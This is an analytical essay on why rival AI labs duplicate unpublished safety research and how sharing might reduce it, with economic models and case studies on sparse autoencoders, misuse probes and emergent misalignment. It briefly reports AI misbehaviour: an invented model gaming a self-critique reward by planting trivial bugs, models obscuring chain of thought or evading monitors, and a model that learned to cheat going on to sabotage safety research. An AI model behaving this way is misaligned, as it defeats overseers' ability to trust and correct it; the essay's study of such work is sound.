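# Duplicated safety research at competing AI labs and ways to reduce it

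## Why rival AI labs repeat each other's safety research

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains AI models among the most capable of the day. Few organisations can afford to train them. Training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The labs sell competing products and also do safety research, which means making AI systems behave as intended (alignment research), testing them for dangerous abilities and preventing their misuse.

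Each lab keeps part of its safety research private, so a second lab may unknowingly duplicate work that the first has already done or is doing. Duplication differs from replication, which deliberately repeats known work to check whether the result holds. Outsiders can do only some of this research because, as OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* points out, part of it depends on access to frontier models and a great deal of computing. When a lab withholds a result that required those resources, the people best placed to find it again work for its competitors.

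Safety effort is very uneven across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading companies in the United States, China and Europe. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A company without such a team does little research that could duplicate another lab's, so duplication mostly concerns the few labs with large safety programmes.

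### What the safety teams do

Some researchers work on training methods. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred. But people cannot reliably judge answers they do not understand, so the labs are looking for methods that would still work on more capable models. One candidate is debate, where two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a weaker judge decides between them.

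Interpretability researchers try to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts a person can read, which might one day expose a hidden goal. Other teams test for dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's *Research* page, its Frontier Red Team studies what frontier models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Labs also work on safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse, banning accounts, or running "probes", small detectors that read a model's internal activity and flag suspicious requests.

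The labs publish a good deal of safety research. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page lists 51 posts from the alignment team, 38 from the Frontier Red Team and 35 from the interpretability team.

### From an internal memo to a paper, or nowhere

A result typically begins as an internal memo, perhaps a page of text and a few graphs. If the researchers have time and the company agrees, they can expand it into a paper. The result may also appear in a system card, the document that a company releases with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. System cards describe the released model, so there is little reason to include an idea that wasn't used in that model.

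OpenAI, at least, used to lack a good outlet for safety research that fell between a memo and a full paper. An employee who joined its alignment team found more safety research there than expected, and wrote in *Announcing*, the post that launched the company's alignment blog, that the work "didn't really have a place to go". *Hello World* describes the blog as a lab notebook for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper", including work that would otherwise have stayed unpublished.

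Other results are used in a product but not published. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, review two years of work by Google DeepMind's main team for severe AI risks. They report that most of the team's work on mitigations is unpublished. They also say that its experiments on debate, which take up most of one sub-team's effort, are work that "has not been published yet". The reasons for not publishing range from lack of time to commercial caution.

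### One failed method at three labs

An invented case shows how the repetition arises. Researchers at Lab A want a coding model to admit its mistakes, so during training they reward it for pointing out flaws in its own code. This works on small models, but a large one learns to plant trivial bugs and report those, and it does not report the serious ones. After four months of work, the five researchers write a two-page memo giving the model size at which the method failed and a guess at why, then move on.

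The memo stays inside Lab A without anyone deciding to keep it secret. Writing a paper would take several more weeks, and there would be little to put in it beyond the fact that the method failed. The next system card doesn't mention the method because Lab A did not use it on the released model.

Three months after Lab A, Lab B's researchers have the same idea from reading the same public literature. They find nothing in print against it, which they take as a mild reason to go ahead. Four months later, they write a memo with the same conclusions as Lab A's. Someone at Lab C then hears at a conference that Lab B "looked into it and dropped it", but not why. Lab B may have set the reward too high, lost interest, or run short of chips, so Lab C runs the experiment too.

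If each of the three labs spends what Lab A spent, the total is 60 person-months. With the memo, the other two might have spent two person-months each on a quick check, for a total of 24. In that case, the memo would have saved 36 person-months, plus the computing.

Labs probably repeat each other's failures more often than their successes. Other labs tend to hear about a method that works because it appears in a product or a paper, while a dropped method gives people much less to talk about. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on unpublished work at the labs, cites a former OpenAI employee who said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

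Labs do sometimes publish failures. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its work into sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into many separate features in the hope that each stands for one concept. When the team applied them to practical tasks, the results were mostly negative. It moved most of its effort elsewhere and announced this in a public progress update, which Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* entry lists under a title beginning "Negative Results". Shah and Farquhar believe this change significantly influenced interpretability research outside the company, though they are judging their own team's influence. Whatever its influence, the update let anyone considering sparse autoencoders for the same tasks read the results first.

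### The argument in five premises

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a legal paper, lists avoiding redundant work as a benefit of sharing between labs and says that sharing information about incidents prevents repeated mistakes. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that if labs do not share, each needs its own copy of every research team. The essay adds that university researchers have to guess what the labs are doing, so they may repeat hidden work or avoid an obvious topic because they wrongly assume that a lab has it covered. Its evidence is testimony from current and former staff, and its author calls parts of it speculative.

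Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The labs work on the same safety problems.
2. They withhold a substantial part of the results.
3. Others therefore repeat withheld work.
4. Much of that repetition is worth less than new work would be.
5. Some arrangement reduces it at an acceptable legal, commercial and security cost.

Showing that labs duplicate each other's research would require a list of what each lab works on. The list would have to be detailed enough to distinguish labs doing the same project from labs studying the same topic, because two teams can both study interpretability for years without running the same experiment.

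The ideal figure for premise 2 would be the share of finished results that each lab never releases, but only the labs could count that. Outsiders can instead look at the labs' publication rules, what their staff say, and cases where a lab describes work it has not released.

The inference in premise 3 needs support, because labs could hide a lot of research and still repeat little of each other's work. This could happen if most of what they hide concerns quirks of their own systems, or if people who change employers carry the lessons with them. Someone with access to two labs' project records could test the inference directly by comparing them. When two labs publish the same finding within weeks of each other, that is also evidence of duplication, but it is skewed because it misses duplicated work that was never published.

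Evaluating Premise 4 requires estimating the resources a repeat uses and how often it corrects the original, then comparing that with what the same people would have found by working on something new. Some repeats catch errors, so not all repetition is waste.

Premise 5 depends on how well pooling research has worked for rivals in other industries, what competition law allows, and what attackers could do with the shared findings. A new arrangement would also have to improve on existing channels, chiefly the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several labs exchange some information.

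### How far the labs' published work overlaps

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* to show funders what the companies were already doing, partly so that the funders would not pay for the same work twice. They drew up eleven categories of research from existing agendas and conversations with experts. Then they collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had released between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and put each in the single category that fitted best.

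| Topic | What the researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train on human preferences even where people struggle to judge the output | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turn a model's internal numbers into readable concepts | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities | 9 |
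| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce a tendency to gather power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe by construction, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 |
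| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm from a model whose aims conflict with its developer's | 0 |

Four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, but one company may have written most of the papers on a topic. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic (their final tally for the topic is 19), which is roughly two thirds of the second-largest topic. The topics are also broad. "Enhancing human feedback" includes both routine methods that every chatbot company uses and speculative ones such as debate.

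Delaney and colleagues reviewed only published work, which they call potentially a significant limitation. They expect it to matter most for robustness, where publishing may show attackers what they have to defeat. To compensate, they also considered what each company stands to gain from each topic in reputation, regulatory compliance and more useful products. This half of the study may be the more informative one for premise 1, because the three companies face much the same customers and regulators, and the same incentives should draw their unpublished work towards the same topics.

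The incentives also suggested where research would remain scarce. Delaney and colleagues named three topics with few or no papers and little prospect of more: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They expected work on control to grow if outsiders showed it was promising.

Coding errors and search rules can change counts like these. The summary on IAPS's website still gives the first version's count of 61 papers, which predates the correction of an error in the authors' code. The count of zero for multi-agent safety is partly due to the search rules, which missed relevant DeepMind papers that lacked the right words in their titles or had a first author from elsewhere.

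The IAPS map also reflects research only as of mid-2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers up to March 2025 and adds Meta and Microsoft. It includes research on products already in use, which the IAPS map left out, and counts 383 safety and reliability papers with authors at the five companies. Even under this wider definition, the companies' work increasingly concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives and to shared intellectual roots in concern about existential risk, both of which would affect several labs at once.

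The newest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers the papers that three major machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 through 2026. A language model classified all 55,794 by title and abstract and marked 2,328 as safety research. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Google DeepMind researchers are authors on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. The topic totals can't be used to update the IAPS map directly because they cover all authors, most of them outside the labs. They also leave out blog posts and preprints, where labs publish much of their research. For example, the count includes only nine papers on control, although Google DeepMind had published a roadmap for it by July 2026.

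Individual problems reveal more about duplication than the totals do. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and all three labs have published on whether a supervisor can rely on it, though they ran different experiments. OpenAI warned that models may learn to obscure their chain of thought. Anthropic released tests of how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind found that models struggle to evade a monitor when the task is hard enough that they need the chain of thought to solve it.

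Labs sometimes build on each other's published work, as one would hope, since each can read the others' research before starting its own. They also build on each other's tools. Google DeepMind's Gram, an automated system for auditing models, builds on Petri, which Anthropic had released. Shah and Farquhar say their team narrowed the audits to sabotage and made the test scenarios more realistic.

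## When repeated research is wasteful and when it is useful

Labs duplicate research unknowingly and replicate it deliberately. They can also make parallel attempts, in which they pursue the same goal by different routes because nobody can tell in advance which route will work.

How much anyone can learn from a repeated experiment depends partly on whether the second lab knew about the first result. Suppose Lab B tries a training method that failed at Lab A, and it fails again. If Lab B had seen Lab A's memo about the failure, both labs can now be more confident that the method is bad. If Lab B never saw the memo, the second failure is equally good evidence, but nobody can combine it with the first, so each lab still has only one trial to judge by.

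Labs also often have partial knowledge of each other's work. In the invented case above, Lab C had heard that Lab B dropped the method but not why. Lab C ran its experiment because it didn't know the reason, so the experiment still counts as duplication here.

### Ten methods and three labs

Suppose a safety problem has ten candidate methods, all equally likely to be the one that works. Testing a method takes a lab one round and always gives the right answer. A lab that goes through the list alone in random order needs 5.5 trials on average, so three such labs need 16.5. The luckiest lab finds the method after 3.0 rounds on average and the unluckiest after 8.0. (The chance that no lab has found it after *k* rounds is ((10 − *k*)/10)³. Adding this up for *k* from 0 to 9 gives 3.025. The chance that at least one lab is still searching is 1 − (*k*/10)³, which adds up to 7.975.)

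If the labs instead divide the list and share their results, they test three new methods in each round. They have a 30% chance of finishing after three trials, 30% after six, 30% after nine, and 10% after all ten. That averages 6.4 trials and 2.2 rounds, and all three labs get the answer at the same time.

The random order also matters, because labs that read the same papers may all begin with the same favourite idea, or even rank the whole list the same way. The number of trials then stays at 16.5, but the first success comes later.

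| How the labs search | Total trials | Rounds until the first lab succeeds | Rounds until the last lab has the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, in random order | 16.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Alone, same first idea, then random order | 16.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Alone, all in the same order | 16.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| List divided, results shared | 6.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Real labs are probably somewhere between the extremes, since methods that work tend to become known. If the labs search alone in random order but announce a success at once, they all stop after 3.0 rounds and about 9.1 trials. Announcing successes saves 7.4 trials, and dividing the list and sharing failures saves only another 2.7. The unpublished memo about a failed method is therefore a small loss if one of the ten methods works, as this calculation assumes. If none does, there is no success to announce, and the labs working alone run 30 trials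 where 10 would have been enough.

### When a trial can miss

A single experiment can also give a misleading result. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that the performance of misuse detectors of the same design varied a good deal with the random numbers that training started from. A lab that trained one such detector and got a poor result might have given up on a good design.

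Suppose a trial misses a working method 20% of the time. The three cooperating labs then have a 20% chance of testing the whole list without finding the method that works, and if that happens and they don't repeat any tests, they will never find it. A second pass cuts the chance of having missed it to 4%. If they keep going until they succeed, they need an average of 8.9 trials, including about 1.8 repeats, and 3.2 rounds. Three labs working alone would need 24 trials.

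When all ten methods look equally promising, the labs should try each one once before repeating any, because an untried method is five times as likely to succeed on the next trial as one that has failed once. Repeating a failed trial can be the better choice when one method is a strong favourite. Suppose one method starts with a 40% chance of being right and the other nine share the remaining 60% equally. After one failed trial, the favourite still has a 12% chance, against 10% for each of the others, so the best next step is to test it again.

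Repeating a study is useful only if the second trial could succeed where the first went wrong. Rerunning the same code repeats any bugs in it, so a replication is worth more when a different team writes its own code.

### Nelson on parallel attempts

At the RAND Corporation, a research institute, the economist Richard Nelson studied for the US Air Force when to run parallel projects. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that they make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

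A journal version followed in 1961. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through the 1961 paper's main example, the development of a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, tests reveal a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Any other design needs $100 million and 50 months to finish. The Air Force can build several different prototypes at once and complete only one, choosing a good design if it has one.

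With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.36, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million. The second prototype therefore saves $2 million and seven months. Nelson then assumed that each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
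|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to 3, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

Scherer objected that Nelson compared building several prototypes at once with building only one, and left out the option in the last row, which is to build one, test it, and start another only if the first is poor. This plan is the cheapest in the table but also the slowest. At the cost Nelson assigned to delay, building three at once is still best, but if a month of delay cost half a million dollars or less, trying up to three in turn would be better than every parallel plan in the table.

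Scherer's own models give similar results. Running more attempts in parallel is more worthwhile when success is worth more and when each attempt is less likely to succeed. Running them one at a time becomes more attractive when early attempts teach researchers something that improves later ones. His best-known real example is the atomic bomb, for which American officials initially backed five ways of producing fissile material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. Officials changed their view of which methods were most promising several times, and centrifuges, one of the two early favourites, proved unworkable at the time.

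Safety research often meets Nelson's conditions. A pilot study on a small model costs much less than training a frontier model, and researchers disagree about which approaches will last. Nelson warned against "damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts", and the same caution applies to treating the number of labs working on a problem as a measure of waste.

But his savings depend on two conditions that rival labs may not meet. The prototypes have to differ, since a second copy of the same design would add $10 million and save no time. The Air Force also has to see every test result before it picks a design. If three companies each build one prototype and keep the results private, each faces the odds in the first row of the table, and together they spend three times as much as one company would.

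Competition alone doesn't correct wasteful duplication. The probability model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* implies that some duplication is justified when success is uncertain, because it raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but that competing firms may still duplicate too much research.

### Joint research when findings leak

A firm's research also produces spillovers, meaning benefits to other firms that did not pay for it. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models how research spending changes when two competitors plan their research together but still compete for customers.

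In their model, research lowers the cost of making the product. If firm 1 does an amount *x*₁ of research and firm 2 an amount *x*₂, firm 1's cost per unit falls by *x*₁ + β*x*₂, where β, between 0 and 1, measures the spillover. At β = 0.8, a rival's research lowers a firm's cost by 80% as much as the same amount of its own research would, and the firm pays nothing for it. The firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce.

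Research by firm 1 cuts firm 2's costs through the spillover, β, but also makes firm 1 a stronger competitor. In the production stage of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firm 2's output changes in proportion to 2β − 1, so firm 1's research hurts firm 2 when β is below 0.5 and helps it when β is above 0.5. Firms that plan their research together take this effect into account, while firms that plan separately ignore it. Joint planning therefore leads to less research than separate planning when β is below 0.5 and more when it is above.

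The exact amounts of research per firm are:

- planned separately: (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- planned jointly: (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²]

Here *a* is the highest price any customer would pay, *A* is the unit cost before research, *b* is how fast the price falls as output grows, and γ is how fast research gets more expensive. When *b*γ = 2, for example, joint planning raises each firm's research by 78% at β = 0.8 and cuts it by 40% at β = 0.2.

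The model describes firms' incentive to do research. When spillovers are large, separate firms do too little, and joint planning brings the total closer to what would be best for society, though still short of it. A joint safety programme could therefore be worthwhile even if its members ended up spending more. The model can't show whether joint research saves money by removing repeated work, because it assumes that every unit of research lowers costs whatever the other firm has done.

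d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) wrote in an erratum that spillovers are probably larger for precompetitive research, the general work that all rivals need, because firms find it harder to keep the results to themselves. By that reasoning, a general finding about how training shapes a model's behaviour would have large spillovers, while the tuning of one company's misuse filter would have small ones. A lab can also reduce spillovers by not publishing.

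The paper says its simple model ignores "many crucial aspects" of research. For AI safety, the biggest omission may be the protection that safety research can give people who are not customers of either firm. In this model, the firms have no reason to count that benefit, whether they plan together or separately.

### Sparse autoencoders at three labs

Sparse autoencoders, the interpretability tools that Google DeepMind later found disappointing, are the best-documented case of parallel work at the three labs. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which can be active at once, and then reconstructs the original activity from those few. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in the standard design, penalises the total strength of the active features.

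The approach began outside the frontier labs. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted early results in 2022, and Sharkey, Hoagy Cunningham and others followed with a paper in September 2023. On 4 October, Anthropic released *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), which extracted features from a one-layer model. Neither team seems to have known about the other's project until late, so this is about the closest publicly known case to blind duplication. The duplication was useful because the teams applied the method to different models, and to different places inside them, and it worked in both. Cunningham was later an author on Anthropic's next major autoencoder paper, which is one way knowledge moves between groups.

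In the standard sparse autoencoder, the penalty that keeps most features inactive also makes the active ones weaker than they should be. In April 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, avoided this by separating the choice of active features from the estimate of their strength. The researchers thanked Glen Taggart, who had found in parallel that a similar method helped, for giving them more confidence in their results.

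Anthropic and OpenAI then published papers on large autoencoders 16 days apart. On 21 May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but 65% were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (pieces of text). On 6 June, OpenAI reported that it had trained a 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4. The programmer Willison (2024) described this as a similar result that day in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*.

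*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), did add something. Its TopK design keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, which removes the need for the penalty. A different starting point for training and an extra training term kept dead features to 7%. That left about 15 million live features, compared with 12 million in Anthropic's larger autoencoder, though the two labs were studying different models. Gao and colleagues also tested TopK against Google DeepMind's gated design and found TopK better overall.

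OpenAI's researchers knew Anthropic's work. They cited its papers, used its definition of a dead feature, and thanked researchers at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind for discussions. But they had probably done most of their own work before 21 May, since 16 days would have been very quick for training on 40 billion tokens and writing up the results. Some waste is plausible. About 22 million features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder were dead, and Templeton and colleagues expected that better training might reduce the number. OpenAI may already have had a training method that would do this, though the papers don't show when it was ready.

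### What followed for sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind reversed course in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the detector's training data. A linear probe, the simplest kind of probe, was nearly perfect. Detectors built on about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

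The team called this disheartening but not enough to change course on its own. They changed course because several other projects, on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, also had negative results. As with the 20% miss rate in the worked example, one failure could have been bad luck or a badly chosen task, but repeated failures made that less likely.

The failures were not all independent, though. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar negative conclusion about probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also signed the Google DeepMind post, so counting papers would overstate how many separate groups had checked.

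The earlier parallel work also shared a weakness. The labs compared designs largely by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activity with few active features. Gao and colleagues recognised that this was not the real goal and added other measures. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, despite accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Trying several designs does not protect against a flawed measure if every team relies on it.

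On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of autoencoders and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models. The company has kept supplying such tools to others, although *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that the team has given basic research on them a lower priority. Producing the set involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to a company statement in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Few outside groups could afford to do that themselves, so publishing the set prevents a good deal of repetition, whatever one thinks of autoencoders.

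### Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use separate classifiers to catch dangerous requests that the model fails to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early Anthropic system that resisted many kinds of jailbreak but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Every lab with the same problem therefore had a reason to look for a cheaper method.

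Probes were the obvious candidate because they reuse activity that the model has already computed. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published systems that first use a probe, which takes little compute, and then a check that takes more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's system, in which a linear probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of a probe and a separate classifier. In Google DeepMind's system, a language model decides the cases where the probe is uncertain.

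Kramár and colleagues cite Anthropic's work, including an earlier study of two-stage classifiers, and use one of Anthropic's probe designs as a baseline, so this is not the duplication that the dates alone could suggest. The two-stage idea is also much older than either lab's system. Google DeepMind added a solution for long inputs, where existing probes did badly because a harmful passage may be a small part of the text. Its new probes respond to the highest-scoring parts. Consulting the language model in about 8% of cases gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

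Later in the year, a third developer used what both labs had published. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). They labelled each part of a conversation separately so the probe could learn to tell a harmful request from a harmless refusal that follows it. At a setting that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text.

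Developers can avoid only some of this repetition. A probe reads the internal activity of one particular model, so a probe trained on Gemini is no use for Beam. Each developer has to train its own probes, but developers can share the design, training data and code. For the Reflection paper, Alfano and colleagues repeated some of the coding because another team had described how to run probes inside the software that serves a model to users but had not released its version.

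### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Most studies of "emergent misalignment" replicate or extend earlier ones. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, most of them outside the frontier labs, reported that they had trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in other settings and in June 2025 reported internal features linked to it, which they had located with sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind had moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders three months earlier, so the result is a point in favour of labs using different methods. The OpenAI researchers also found that a small amount of training on good examples could largely reverse the effect. In November 2025 Anthropic showed that the effect could arise in a more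 realistic setting, when a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave elsewhere, including by sabotaging safety research.

Each later group knew the original finding and changed something important about the experiment. If the first result had stayed inside one company, the others might have found the same behaviour in their own models and had to work out from scratch what it was.

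### The overlap nobody can see

The three cases come from published work, and useful kinds of repetition are more likely to be published. Teams preparing a paper read and cite what others have done and look for something to add. If a team instead repeats another lab's unpublished failure, it has nothing to cite and may not publish its own result.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much the labs' unpublished work overlaps, and the published cases can't provide one. Unpublished work might overlap more than published work, because a lab can't deliberately avoid repeating work it doesn't know about. It might also overlap less, if much of it is as specific to one company as training a probe for Gemini.

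### If AI agents do the research

AI systems already do some of this work. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, to search for better probes. AlphaEvolve started from a known design and found one that beat the other baselines.

Cheaper labour only partly reduces the cost of a repeated trial. Suppose that labour and computing each cost one unit per trial in the ten-method example. Dividing the list and sharing results saves 10.1 trials, or 20.2 units. If agents cut the cost of labour by 90%, the saving falls to 11.1 units, of which 10.1 are computing. If labs then use the cheap labour to run more experiments, they reach the limit on chips sooner, and every repeated trial takes the place of a new one. Kramár and colleagues had to consider this limit. Training probes directly on long inputs would have cost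 over ten times as much, and they note that it would also have made the AlphaEvolve search significantly more expensive.

Agents also make it easier for labs to share research. They can turn a two-page memo into a readable report, which removes one common reason failures go unpublished, and they can rerun another lab's experiment to check it. They don't reduce labs' commercial reasons for withholding results.

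Because language models learn from much of the same public text, agents at three companies might rank ten candidate methods in nearly the same order. In the worked example, that delays the first success from 3.0 rounds to 5.5 without saving any trials. This is a conjecture, but developers already try to prevent such sameness within their own systems. For example, the agent that Alfano and colleagues built to attack their model has a catalogue of tactics in its instructions to encourage variety. Each lab could, on its own, make its agents vary the order in which they try ideas, which would bring the delay back down to 3.0 rounds. Reducing it to 2.2 would require the labs to tell each other what they are testing.

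## What the labs withhold and why

How much more the labs could share with each other depends on what they withhold now and why. The best evidence would be a lab's written publication rules. The next best is testimony from a named employee, because colleagues can dispute it in public, followed by anonymous accounts. Most of what outsiders know is testimony, and nearly all of it concerns Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

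### Google DeepMind

The firmest statement about Google DeepMind was signed by Shah and Farquhar and covers only their team. They said that most of the team's work on mitigations was unpublished as of July 2026.

The evidence about DeepMind as a whole comes from anonymous sources. In April 2025 the Financial Times cited seven current and former scientists in reporting that the company vetted research papers more strictly, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had begun to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper deserved publication.

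ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers never come out, including those with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and those in which Gemini compares badly with a competitor. Researchers also told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. According to the blogger Berkowitz, Google DeepMind replied that under its process researchers learn early what they can publish, which saves wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

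The newspaper's report covered AI research in general, so it doesn't show how often the rules stop a safety paper. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today, but they described the design behind modern language models and had little to do with safety. A paper on flaws in OpenAI's models could well be safety research. If the embargo applies to safety papers, it is long enough to cause duplication. In the invented case, each lab spent four months on the failed training method, so a rival could start and finish the same work before a six-month embargo ended.

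Public documents can also come late. In 2025 Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and published a six-page model card, its version of a system card, three weeks later. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers called this a breach of trust and complained that the card had no substantive detail about outside testing. A spokesperson defended the company. Other labs often learn about a competitor's safeguards from such documents, so they have to guess when one is late or lacks detail.

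A more recent dispute is about what staff may say. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, cites a Washington Post report that dozens of Google DeepMind employees in London had discussed a non-disparagement clause, which many had signed as a condition of employment. The employees quoted are anonymous, and the clause restricts criticism of the company, not the publication of papers. It might still discourage researchers from telling each other informally about failures, if they worry that "we tried that and it didn't work" counts as criticism.

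### OpenAI, Anthropic and the others

Two people who have worked at OpenAI seem to disagree about how much of its safety work it publishes, but both may be right. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes them both. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster. French-Owen had seen more staff working on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to make biological weapons, than on theoretical ones. A company can spend years protecting a product against practical risks without producing a research paper.

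Gao added that he might be unusual, because he is good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, said he had met resistance on a few projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to existential risk.

The essay's author also spoke to anonymous former OpenAI employees. One, a policy researcher, said that over several years it had become harder to get approval to publish, especially for a paper that describes a problem without offering a solution. Another recalled that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's alignment blog what the approval process stops.

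The evidence on Anthropic is more limited and comes mainly from two anonymous interviews by the same author. In late 2023 a prominent member of the technical staff said that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt the company commercially, though it didn't publish everything. In 2025 a lead researcher said that staff were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weighed how useful a result would be against the effort of writing it up. Both were describing their own employer, and neither indicated how much research went unpublished.

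In October 2026, Anthropic did give one outside group, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, more freedom to publish. Neely (2026) summarises the terms in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*. Six METR staff are joining with access to Anthropic's hardware, offices and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set in advance, although it decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. The assessments concern the risks from Anthropic's models, so they may contain little about failed experiments that another lab could avoid repeating.

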